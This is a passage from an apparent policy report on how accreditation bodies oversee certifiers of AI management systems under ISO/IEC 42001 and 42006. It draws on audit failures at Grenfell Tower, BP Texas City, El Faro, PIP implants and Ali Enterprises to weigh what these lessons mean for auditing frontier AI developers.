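A client may refuse to let ANAB watch its audit, but the certification body must then tell ANAB and either remove ANAB's symbol from the certificate or withdraw the certificate. If the client switches to another certification body to avoid being watched, that body may not issue it an ANAB-accredited certificate. ANAB also informs accreditation bodies abroad. A developer that cared more about secrecy than about the symbol could still keep an unaccredited certificate.

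### Surveillance and sanctions

ANAB first returns to a certification body's office about six months after first accrediting it, or twelve months after the initial office assessment, whichever comes first. After that it normally visits every year. It can add visits or witnessed audits if the certification body is growing quickly, attracts several complaints, or has a relationship that could create a conflict of interest. Such a conflict might arise if a small certification body had just signed a frontier developer as its largest client.

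If ANAB finds a major nonconformity, one that raises significant doubt about the credibility of a certification body's certificates, the body has 30 days to explain the cause and submit a corrective plan. It has 60 days to provide evidence that it has carried out the plan, unless it and ANAB agree on a longer period. A body that misses the first deadline is suspended immediately. If it misses the second, ANAB's staff recommend suspension. For a minor nonconformity, the body has 90 days to provide the evidence.

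A suspended certification body may not issue new accredited certificates but must continue surveillance and recertification audits of existing clients. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the certification body must try to withdraw its ANAB-accredited certificates within 90 days, and its clients can move to another accredited body.

When ANAB suspends a certification body, it publishes the body's name, the dates and a broad reason, such as "nonconformance" or "financial". A reader would not be able to tell whether the nonconformance involved an unsuitable audit team at a frontier developer or the audit of an online shop. ANAB keeps its assessment reports confidential unless the certification body consents to their release or the law requires it, though it makes an exception for peer evaluators and some industry bodies that have signed confidentiality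 agreements.

### How UKAS built its programme

In mid-2024 UKAS had six applications from AI certifiers for its pilot and was still writing the competence criteria for its own assessment teams. It was also working out how to divide the field into scopes, "taking account of the current certification activities" of the applicants. It consulted other national accreditation bodies and hoped to begin assessments that autumn, though it warned that emerging standards such as ISO/IEC 42006 could affect the timing. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reported the same plans that July.

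UKAS did not list the assessors' competence criteria in its announcement, so an outsider could not tell from it whether the assessors needed to understand dangerous-capability tests or only AI management in general.

UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest*, which closed on 30 June 2025, required certification bodies to state how many clients they had or expected and when those clients would be ready for audit. UKAS also asked how many unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they had issued and in which countries. It asked how they defined the scope of a certificate and requested examples to help develop the programme.

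Learning from applicants was a practical way for UKAS to start in a new field, because it could see where real audits went wrong before settling its approach. This also gave the certification bodies some influence over how UKAS would assess them. ISOQAR, one of the participants, contributed to "the early refinement of the accreditation approach", according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). Certification bodies whose clients were mostly ordinary businesses would have had little reason to ask for a separate category for frontier developers.

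BSI announced on 25 November 2025 that it had received the first UKAS accreditation (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). By March 2026, ISOQAR had followed, naming IT and telecommunications, retail, health care, manufacturing and car-making as the sectors it would serve. LRQA has also announced its accreditation. UKAS has since closed the pilot.

### The American, Canadian and Indian programmes

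ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, eighteen months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. In an early report on the programme, ANAB described demand as "enormous". A few of its fifteen applicant and accredited bodies were then nearing the end of the initial process. At least one of them, Schellman, was already accredited in November 2024, when AWS announced its own accredited certificate. Later additions include DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026), BSI in March 2026, and Perry Johnson Registrars.

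ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among its requirements, along with its own Accreditation Rule 59 for the programme. Before July 2025, it must have relied on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its own rules, perhaps with a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no minimum for AI experience or audit time, so any common minimum would have had to come from ANAB or the draft.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) began its pilot even earlier, before ISO published ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* describes two tracks. SCC tested audits of whole organisations against the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in one, and reviews of particular AI products and services under the rules for product certification in the other. SCC wanted to see how a company's management controls connected to evidence about its products, a connection that an ordinary ISO/IEC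 42001 audit can leave unexamined.

The pilot led SCC to tighten its expectations for evidence and change its training for assessors. It also showed that companies need inventories of their AI systems, records of where their data comes from, and better management of the risks of using someone else's model. SCC then accredited MHM Advisory, its first certification body for the standard.

India's NABCB, which has no separate sectors for different kinds of AI, also began with the draft of ISO/IEC 42006.

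### Moving accredited bodies to ISO/IEC 42006

When ISO revises a standard for certification bodies, accreditation bodies usually set a deadline for meeting the new version. After ISO published new rules for information security certifiers in March 2024, IAF (2024) issued a mandatory document on the change. ANSI reported that ANAB gave those certifiers 24 months, until 31 March 2026, to make the change, and would use the new version for all initial assessments from 31 March 2025 at the latest. UKAS has published similar arrangements for privacy certifiers in *Transition arrangements for PIMS*.

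The clearest AI example is from Canada. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) accredited MHM Advisory against the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 so that services could start, then began moving the firm to the final edition after July 2025. All later applicants have to meet the final edition from the start.

In India, NABCB's accreditation criteria applied the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 only until ISO published the final version. NABCB kept that wording when it reissued the criteria with a new office address in January 2026, even though the final version had been out for six months. Its April 2026 checklist uses the clauses of the final 2025 edition.

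UKAS and ANAB both name the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 42006 on their programme pages, but neither page gives a date by which bodies accredited earlier had to comply with it. UKAS announced BSI's accreditation four months after the standard came out and cited only ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the basis. It may well have assessed BSI against the new requirements too, since it had planned for them from the start of the pilot.

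ANAB's manual allows two approaches to a transition. For minor changes, a certification body can declare that it has met the new requirements, and ANAB checks the declaration at its next assessment. A false declaration is grounds for suspension or withdrawal. For larger changes, ANAB can review the body's documents or carry out an assessment first. The second approach would suit ISO/IEC 42006 better because its additions are substantial.

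The gap matters to anyone relying on an early certificate. Anthropic's, for example, dates from January 2025, and a reader would need to ask Schellman or ANAB when the company's auditors first had to meet ISO/IEC 42006.

### Whether any accreditation body is ready for frontier models

None of the four accreditation bodies has announced a scope for frontier models, or assessors with experience testing such models for dangerous capabilities. UKAS has contracted AI specialists, and ANAB can add technical experts to its assessment teams. These specialists and experts could include people who know frontier models well, but the published requirements do not guarantee it.

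SCC comes closest to acknowledging the problem. It concluded from its pilot that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that in higher-risk settings auditors should use it with a sector- or application-specific scheme. Such a scheme would add testable criteria and sampling rules, as schemes for food safety and sustainable forestry do. SCC expects this to reduce differences in interpretation and make witnessing more precise. If a scheme required auditors of a frontier developer to ask for the results of every biological evaluation, an assessor could check whether they had done so instead of forming a general impression of their competence.

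A separate scope would also let an accreditation body require a certification body to pass a witnessed audit at one frontier developer before certifying others. The accreditation body could later remove that scope without stopping the certification body's work for banks and retailers. ANAB already has procedures for expanding and reducing scopes, and can require a witnessed audit for an expansion.

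The small number of frontier developers would make witnessed audits hard to arrange. Several certification bodies might apply for the scope when only one or two developers were due for an audit, and a body without a suitable client could not demonstrate its competence under observation. ANAB's manual allows ANAB to reduce a body's scope if it has no clients whose audits can be witnessed. An accreditation body might have to accept a simulated audit, using invented records and a real but older model, until the certification body had a suitable client.

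In the meantime, the accreditation body could borrow an evaluator from a government institute for a single assessment. The evaluator would have to keep what they saw confidential, and the certification body could object to the choice if it had a good reason. Borrowing would cost less than hiring permanent staff, though the institutes have few evaluators to spare.

### Legal standing and unaccredited certificates

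The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes UKAS as a non-profit company that operates under a memorandum of understanding with the government. The government appointed it the national accreditation body in 2009, and it was the only body performing that function in Britain at the time of the Grenfell Tower fire. UKAS can suspend or withdraw a certification body's accreditation, but it cannot fine the body or order it to stop working.

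ANAB belongs to ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, and its authority over certification bodies comes from the agreements they sign with it. It has competitors, including the International Accreditation Service, which accredited the body that certified Microsoft. A certification body unhappy with one American accreditation body can therefore apply to another, an option it would not have in Britain.

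Both organisations charge the bodies they assess, and fees are UKAS's main source of income. They therefore have the same conflict of interest with certification bodies that certification bodies have with their clients. The conflict is probably milder for UKAS, because it has no domestic rival and accredits many bodies, but a large certification body that buys accreditation for dozens of standards is still an important customer.

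Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and sell it a certificate without approval from UKAS or ANAB. Some certification bodies do this while they wait for accreditation. UKAS assumed as much when it asked applicants how many such certificates they had issued.

Certificates that a body issued before ANAB accredited it do not automatically become accredited. Clients whose audits ANAB watched during the application can receive an accredited certificate at once. Others must normally first pass a surveillance or recertification audit after the accreditation date, and the certification body may not backdate the new certificate. ANAB can make an exception if another member of the international recognition arrangement had already accredited the body for the same standard.

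Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns buyers about cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers, whose competence or impartiality nobody has independently checked. Costa's firm sells the accredited alternative, but customers can easily check for accreditation themselves by looking for an accreditation body's symbol on the certificate and the certifier's name in that body's public directory.

### UKAS and the Grenfell Tower fire

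The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire examined how UKAS supervised organisations whose judgement people's lives depended on. The fire, in a London block of flats on 14 June 2017, killed 72 people. It spread mainly because the building was clad in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The manufacturer, Arconic, had sold the panels with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which UKAS had accredited.

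UKAS's policy was to assess each of the BBA's certification schemes at least once every four years. The Inquiry found that between 2008 and 2016 UKAS assessed the scheme for walls and cladding only once, in 2009. UKAS tended to check whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. The contract for Arconic's panels described one of those steps only as "behaviour under fire", so UKAS could not tell from it what the BBA's staff should have done, or whether they had done it well.

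UKAS also relied on the bodies it accredited to report their own failures, and it seldom made unannounced visits. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire performance in its certificate for another product, Kingspan's K15 insulation. The BBA did not tell UKAS or record the matter where UKAS's assessors would have found it.

UKAS's visits to the BBA after the Grenfell Tower fire were little better. In July 2017 its assessors required only two corrections to the certificate for Arconic's panels, both of which the BBA had already identified. They did not notice that Arconic's original fire certificates covered the panels only when riveted, whereas builders also used them folded into hanging trays called cassettes. They also did not question why the BBA had let Arconic negotiate the certificate's wording. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, so the period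 under review included his own time there. UKAS allowed this because its policy required a gap of only two years.

The Inquiry found similar weaknesses in UKAS's supervision of the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a laboratory that carried out large-scale fire tests. UKAS witnessed one such test between 2012 and 2016 and had no record of witnessing any in the four years before that. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE's documents and internal audits. When BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that version. The same assessor made many adverse findings at the next routine assessment a few months later.

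The Inquiry concluded that UKAS "left a great deal to trust" and should have been more searching, even sceptical. It called voluntary accreditation without powers of enforcement "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because a certification body could decline to take part.

During the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, UKAS accepted that its systems needed improvement. It changed its standard terms so that confidentiality no longer prevents it from disclosing fraud or a risk to people's health or safety, and it made the duty to report important problems more explicit. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) published a statement from UKAS on its reforms, with attachments that include a job description for an accreditation specialist in construction. When the Inquiry's final report came out, UKAS said it had already implemented important lessons and would continue the work.

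### How product certification differs

The BBA certified products under ISO/IEC 17065, and its certificate for the panels described how they would perform in a fire. Arconic gave the certificate to a cladding contractor to support the use of the panels on Grenfell Tower. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not describe how an AI model will perform, so a poor audit is less likely to lead directly to a disaster than a false statement about cladding is.

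A poor audit of an AI management system would also be harder to discover. UKAS could have compared the BBA's statements with the fire tests and seen that they did not match. An AI certification file records the auditors' judgement that the company's management system meets the standard, but it contains no claim about the model that an assessor could compare with test results. The Inquiry criticised UKAS for concentrating on the BBA's general procedures at the expense of its technical assessments. In management-system certification, assessors have mostly procedures to examine, so the witnessed audit is especially important.

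Other failings had little to do with the kind of certificate and could also happen in the accreditation of AI certifiers. UKAS missed its own deadlines for assessments, trusted organisations that concealed their errors, and softened a report after a complaint. The Inquiry's evidence shows that annual visits, technical committees and a power to suspend were not enough, even in a field where the dangers were much better understood than those of frontier AI. It does not show that the AI programme is lax, because it concerns older programmes and only a few organisations, and UKAS has since changed its procedures.

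UKAS also had a technical committee for construction, but that committee did not discuss fire testing or the fire safety of products after 2000. UKAS's new AI committee could likewise spend its time on common uses of AI and leave out catastrophic risk, unless someone puts the subject on the agenda.

### Reforms up to 2026

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over assessing products. The UK government says in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* that it accepted every recommendation addressed to it. But Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025 that private certification bodies and laboratories would continue to assess products.

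Instead, the UK government proposed much closer supervision in its *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, published on 25 February 2026 (UK government, *National regulation*). Every British body that tests or certifies construction products would need a licence from the national regulator (Mills & Reeve, *Construction products regulatory reforms*). According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime*, the government would also build up public laboratories for enforcement and research.

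Several of the proposals deal with information that the BBA and UKAS lacked. Manufacturers would have to give a certification body any relevant past test results, including failures, and share later results that might affect the certificate. Certification bodies would have to take reasonable steps to keep their certificates accurate. The regulator could demand data on product pass and fail rates to help it choose which bodies to inspect. The UK government has since closed its consultation on the white paper and published a response.

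Similar rules would help with frontier AI, because an auditor with a legal right to see failed safety tests would not depend on the developer to disclose them. But the white paper covers only construction products, so a British firm that certifies AI management systems would need neither a licence nor accreditation.

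## What certified management systems have shown in other hazardous industries

Shipping companies, factories and medical device makers have run audited management systems for decades. Researchers have compared injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces, and official investigators have examined disasters at companies whose systems had passed audits. Certified workplaces often have somewhat fewer injuries, although certification may not be the reason. It is much less clear whether certification reduces the risk of rare disasters.

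### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001, a British standard that took effect in 1999, set requirements for managing health and safety at work. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 concerned the management system and not its results. A speaker on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certification body LRQA, points out that certification does not require any particular level of safety performance.

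The most favourable evidence comes from the United States. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the number of injuries changed in each group, so that safety differences that existed before certification were not counted as its effect. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

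They also found a selection effect: the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This may not matter to a customer looking for a safe supplier, but a legislature should consider it before making certification compulsory. A mandate would bring in companies that do not now seek certification, and they might treat the audit as paperwork.

The research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which sells these certificates. BSI overstates the evidence when it calls it conclusive, because nobody assigned the certificates at random. A manager who seeks a certificate may also decide to spend more on safety at the same time, and matching workplaces on their past records cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

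ISO 9001 does not deal with safety, but orderly procedures might prevent some accidents anyway. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, so there is no sign that the standard prevented the most expensive injuries.

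A less encouraging Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14 per cent lower two years before certification and 15 per cent lower three years after it. Adopters may have been safer to begin with, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case certification would explain part of the difference. But the surveillance audits that followed brought no measurable further gain.

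*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies, 1,898 of them certified. The certified companies had fewer minor accidents, at 54 per 1,000 employees against 62, and fewer serious ones, at 0.8 against 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison. The difference in minor accidents became significant after the researchers allowed for industry and company size, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation.

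| Study | Sample | What happened after certification, or how certified companies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 certified American workplaces and matched controls | 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses |
| Levine and Toffel | Nearly 1,000 Californian companies (ISO 9001) | Slightly lower injury rates, no fall in injury costs |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 Danish adopters and 12,297 controls | No further fall in severe accidents |
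| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | 1,898 certified and 3,249 uncertified Spanish companies | Somewhat fewer minor accidents, more fatal ones |

The Spanish survey also shows why researchers need careful comparisons. Certification was most common in dangerous industries. In building, 45 per cent of companies were certified, compared with 29 per cent of organisations in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that companies in dangerous industries may want the certificate for their reputation, and that some adopt the standard only on paper. This is compatible with the American finding, because certification could be more common in dangerous industries and still appeal mainly to the safer companies within them.

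The American and Danish results are harder to reconcile. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a study that starts its comparison before companies begin preparing for certification would credit certification with improvements that a later starting point would miss. Together, the two studies support using a certificate as a sign that a workplace is safer than average, but they provide weaker evidence that certification makes it safer.

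### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

The Spanish survey is poor evidence on whether certified companies have higher or lower death rates. Certified companies reported 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones 0.046, a statistically significant difference. But these figures are averages of each company's rate, so one death at a very small company can change them a lot. A single death at a certified company with two employees would raise the certified average by 0.26, and two such deaths would account for nearly the whole gap.

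Catastrophes are even harder to study. If 300 workplaces each have ten injuries a year, a 20 per cent reduction prevents 600 injuries a year, enough for researchers to detect. Suppose instead that each of ten frontier developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that certification would halve it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 37 per cent without certification and 61 per cent with it. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence that certification worked, and researchers would have to wait for catastrophes to occur to get stronger evidence.

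Injury rates cannot substitute for the missing evidence, because small and large accidents often have different causes. The best-known example is the March 2005 explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City. Workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former American secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

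The Baker Panel's report of January 2007 distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions involving hazardous materials. BP had tracked injury rates closely and taken their improvement as a sign that its processes were safe. But a refinery can reduce injuries by making people wear gloves and hold handrails, and these measures don't prevent a tower from overflowing.

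BP also audited process safety, but the panel found that the audits concentrated on whether the refineries complied with the law and had the required management systems. BP did not use the audits to establish whether those systems were controlling the danger, or how its refineries compared with the best in the industry. The panel was also concerned about the auditors' qualifications and BP's reliance on its own staff as auditors. Some refineries were slow to correct the deficiencies that the audits found.

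These were company audits rather than certification audits, but a certifier of AI management systems could make BP's mistake. A developer might have falling privacy complaints, prompt answers to customers and complete training records, but biological evaluations too weak to reveal a dangerous capability. An auditor would be wrong to treat the first three as evidence about the evaluations.

### The loss of El Faro

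On 1 October 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people aboard died. Its operator, TOTE Services, had a safety management system, as the International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires. Outside auditors must check such a system before a ship can hold a safety management certificate. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) did this for El Faro. ABS is a classification society, a private organisation that sets technical rules for ships and checks that ships comply.

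The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, mostly blamed the captain, who relied on outdated weather information and did too little to avoid the storm. But NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) also lists TOTE's inadequate safety management system among the contributing causes. Investigators found no heavy-weather risk assessment in it. One manual's guidance to captains was to handle the ship properly and secure its equipment, and another's was to avoid severe weather if possible and consult a navigation handbook. Seven of nine other shipping companies in an NTSB survey had heavy-weather checklists, but TOTE apparently had none. During the storm, El Faro's crew did not notice an open hatch that was letting water into a cargo hold.

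TOTE's own audits did not identify these gaps. The manager responsible for the safety system audited the ship in March 2015, seven months before it sank. He thought the crew had implemented the system well, found the records, logbooks and manuals in order, and reported no nonconformities. Such audits usually took him five or six hours. ABS's external audits evidently did not lead TOTE to fill the gaps either.

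Auditors could have found other faults through an ordinary check of records. TOTE's system required annual evaluations of senior officers, but the captain's latest was an unfinished, unsigned draft from October 2014. The company's emergency response team had never practised for flooding. A broken wind gauge would have been harder to catch, because it had apparently failed after the March audit, only two or three months before the voyage.

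The ISM Code requires a company to assess "all identified risks" and establish safeguards, so an auditor could have asked for TOTE's heavy-weather assessment and recorded that it did not exist. However, under this wording, a company that fails to identify a risk could argue that it has nothing to assess. The Coast Guard's own investigation, whose conclusions are reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy* (2017), found that TOTE had not identified heavy weather as a risk in its system, and that the Coast Guard had not used its authority to require companies to identify specific risks. TOTE could hardly have argued in good faith that it had nothing to assess, since its staff told the NTSB that they considered bad weather a danger to their ships.

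Some of the requirements that El Faro did meet were too weak. The ship complied with the applicable stability standards, but the Coast Guard's investigators concluded that it could not have survived uncontrolled flooding of even one cargo hold in that storm. Its open lifeboats, which were useless in a hurricane, also met the rules for a ship of its age.

Other requirements contradicted each other. The ship's inspection certificate required the crew to keep the vents to the cargo holds open at sea, while the stability assessment treated the same vents as closed. Someone checking either document alone could have approved it. In the storm, water probably poured in through the vents. A frontier developer could create a similar contradiction if one team assumed a filter was always on when it assessed a model, and another team switched the filter off for certain customers. An auditor would have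 to compare the two teams' records to notice.

### How the Coast Guard supervised ABS

ABS inspected El Faro under the Coast Guard's Alternate Compliance Program, in which classification societies inspect ships on the government's behalf. When a society audited a safety management system, Coast Guard staff could attend only as observers. They could not make findings, unlike ANAB's assessors at a witnessed audit. According to the NTSB, the Coast Guard had no procedures or authority to assess how well the societies' surveyors performed.

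Many Coast Guard inspectors also lacked the experience to notice what a surveyor had missed. When more senior inspectors examined ships that had passed their surveys, they found serious defects, and some ships were kept in port or scrapped. The NTSB concluded that the programme was not effective and that many ships in it were probably substandard. It recommended that TOTE have its whole safety system audited by someone independent of both the company and its classification society.

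The Coast Guard had received a similar warning three decades earlier. In 1983 the cargo ship Marine Electric sank off Virginia, killing 31 of the 34 people aboard. Coast Guard investigators found that ABS had surveyed the ship poorly and that the Coast Guard's own inspectors lacked the experience to notice. They recommended that the government stop delegating such work to the private sector. The head of the Coast Guard refused, saying that poor surveys of one ship did not justify condemning the whole system, and delegation later increased. That was a reasonable reply, since one wreck cannot show how other surveys were done, but the Coast Guard also rejected a full review of its safety programme, which might have shown whether the problem was widespread.

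### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, set out to deceive its auditors, whereas nobody had hidden the gap that TOTE's auditors missed. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time the French authorities discovered this in 2010, surgeons had fitted PIP implants in hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

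PIP needed a notified body in order to sell its implants in Europe. A notified body is an organisation that a government designates to assess products under European law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that period it did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants examined.

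Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, which would have shown what kind of silicone PIP was buying. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body must compensate patients.

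The ruling shows how a limited duty can let a fraud go undetected. A notified body had to investigate once it had grounds for suspicion, but an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to find any. The law had allowed unannounced visits and tests but did not routinely require them. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. The tests resemble the checks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings.

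ISO/IEC 17021-1 is closer to the old European rule, because it allows unannounced visits but does not make them routine. A dishonest AI developer could show its auditors test results for one version of a model and release another. If the records were consistent, auditors who only read them would probably not notice. Someone who repeated a few of the tests on the released model might notice the switch if the two versions behaved differently enough.

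### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many people inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers child labour, wages, working hours, and health and safety. RINA had relied on a local firm to carry out the audit.

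In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Auditors could not have been expected to predict arson, but they should have caught the problems with the exits, because workers must be able to escape a fire whatever its cause. The managers may have unlocked doors for the auditors' visit, but barred windows would have been harder to hide.

This failure is harder to explain than the other two, since the hazard was visible without a laboratory test or specialist knowledge and the standard already required a safe workplace. The ban on outsourcing in ISO/IEC 42006 would rule out using a local firm, but it does not guarantee that the people who visit a client are any more careful.

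### Why the audits failed

The failures had several causes, and a remedy for one failure would not necessarily have prevented another. The entries below are judgements based on the public record.

| | Criteria | Competence | Time | Independence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Faro | Some too weak or contradictory | Coast Guard inspectors lacked experience | Five or six hours for an internal audit | The manager of the safety system audited it | No sign of it |
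| PIP | No routine duty to test devices or arrive unannounced | Probably not the main problem | Eight visits in about ten years | The manufacturer hired its auditor | Decisive |
| Ali Enterprises | Adequate on fire safety | Probably poor, or the auditors were careless | Unclear | Unclear | Possible |
| BP's refineries | Compliance with the law, not control of the danger | The panel had doubts | Unclear | Heavy reliance on BP's own staff | No sign of it |

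More audit time would probably have helped on El Faro, because an auditor with a second day might have asked for the heavy-weather plan. Extra time would have done little at PIP if TÜV Rheinland had spent the time reading more of the documents the company had prepared. Better experts might have improved BP's audits, but only if BP had also asked them whether its safety systems worked.

Conflicts of interest are harder to assess, and even an independent auditor can miss what it does not examine. TOTE subscribed to an emergency advice service from ABS, which also audited its ship, but in its 81 findings the NTSB did not blame this relationship for the failed audits. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, but the public record does not establish that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a client.

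A certification body could reduce several of these weaknesses at a frontier developer without any change to ISO/IEC 42006. It could compare the developer's risk assessment with those of other developers, as the NTSB did with heavy-weather checklists. If the developer agreed in the contract, it could also make some visits unannounced and have an expert repeat a sample of tests. Because certification bodies compete for clients, these practices would be more likely to last if an accreditation body or a scheme required them.

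### How far the comparison with AI holds

Investigators studied these companies because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how audits can fail but not how often they do. Disasters that audits prevent don't lead to official reports, and there is no count of them. Even in shipping, comparing certified and uncertified operators would be difficult, because the ISM Code applies to most large cargo ships on international voyages and leaves few uncertified ones.

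Researchers could learn more by studying events that often precede disasters. The Baker Panel recommended that BP measure process safety directly, and a refinery can count leaks of flammable gas and overdue inspections of safety equipment. Frontier AI developers might count releases made before testing was complete, safeguards that staff switched off, and dangerous capabilities that they missed but outsiders found. There are so few frontier developers that comparing certified with uncertified ones would still provide weak evidence, but an auditor could track a single company's figures from year to year. The developer would have to define the events strictly and report them honestly, and a rise in the figures might only mean that it had become better at detecting the events.

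The older hazards were also much better understood. Sailors knew what a hurricane could do to a ship, chemists could tell medical silicone from industrial silicone, and anyone who inspected the exits in Karachi would have seen what was wrong with them. The dangers of frontier models are harder to recognise, so failures of criteria and competence are likely to be more common in AI than they were in these industries.

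Frontier developers may be easier to check in one respect. Few outsiders had any reason to examine El Faro, a forty-year-old cargo ship, whereas thousands of people probe a new AI model within days of its release and publish what they find. An auditor can compare those findings with the developer's own tests. But outsiders cannot probe a model that a company uses only internally, so there the auditor depends on the company's own records, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP.
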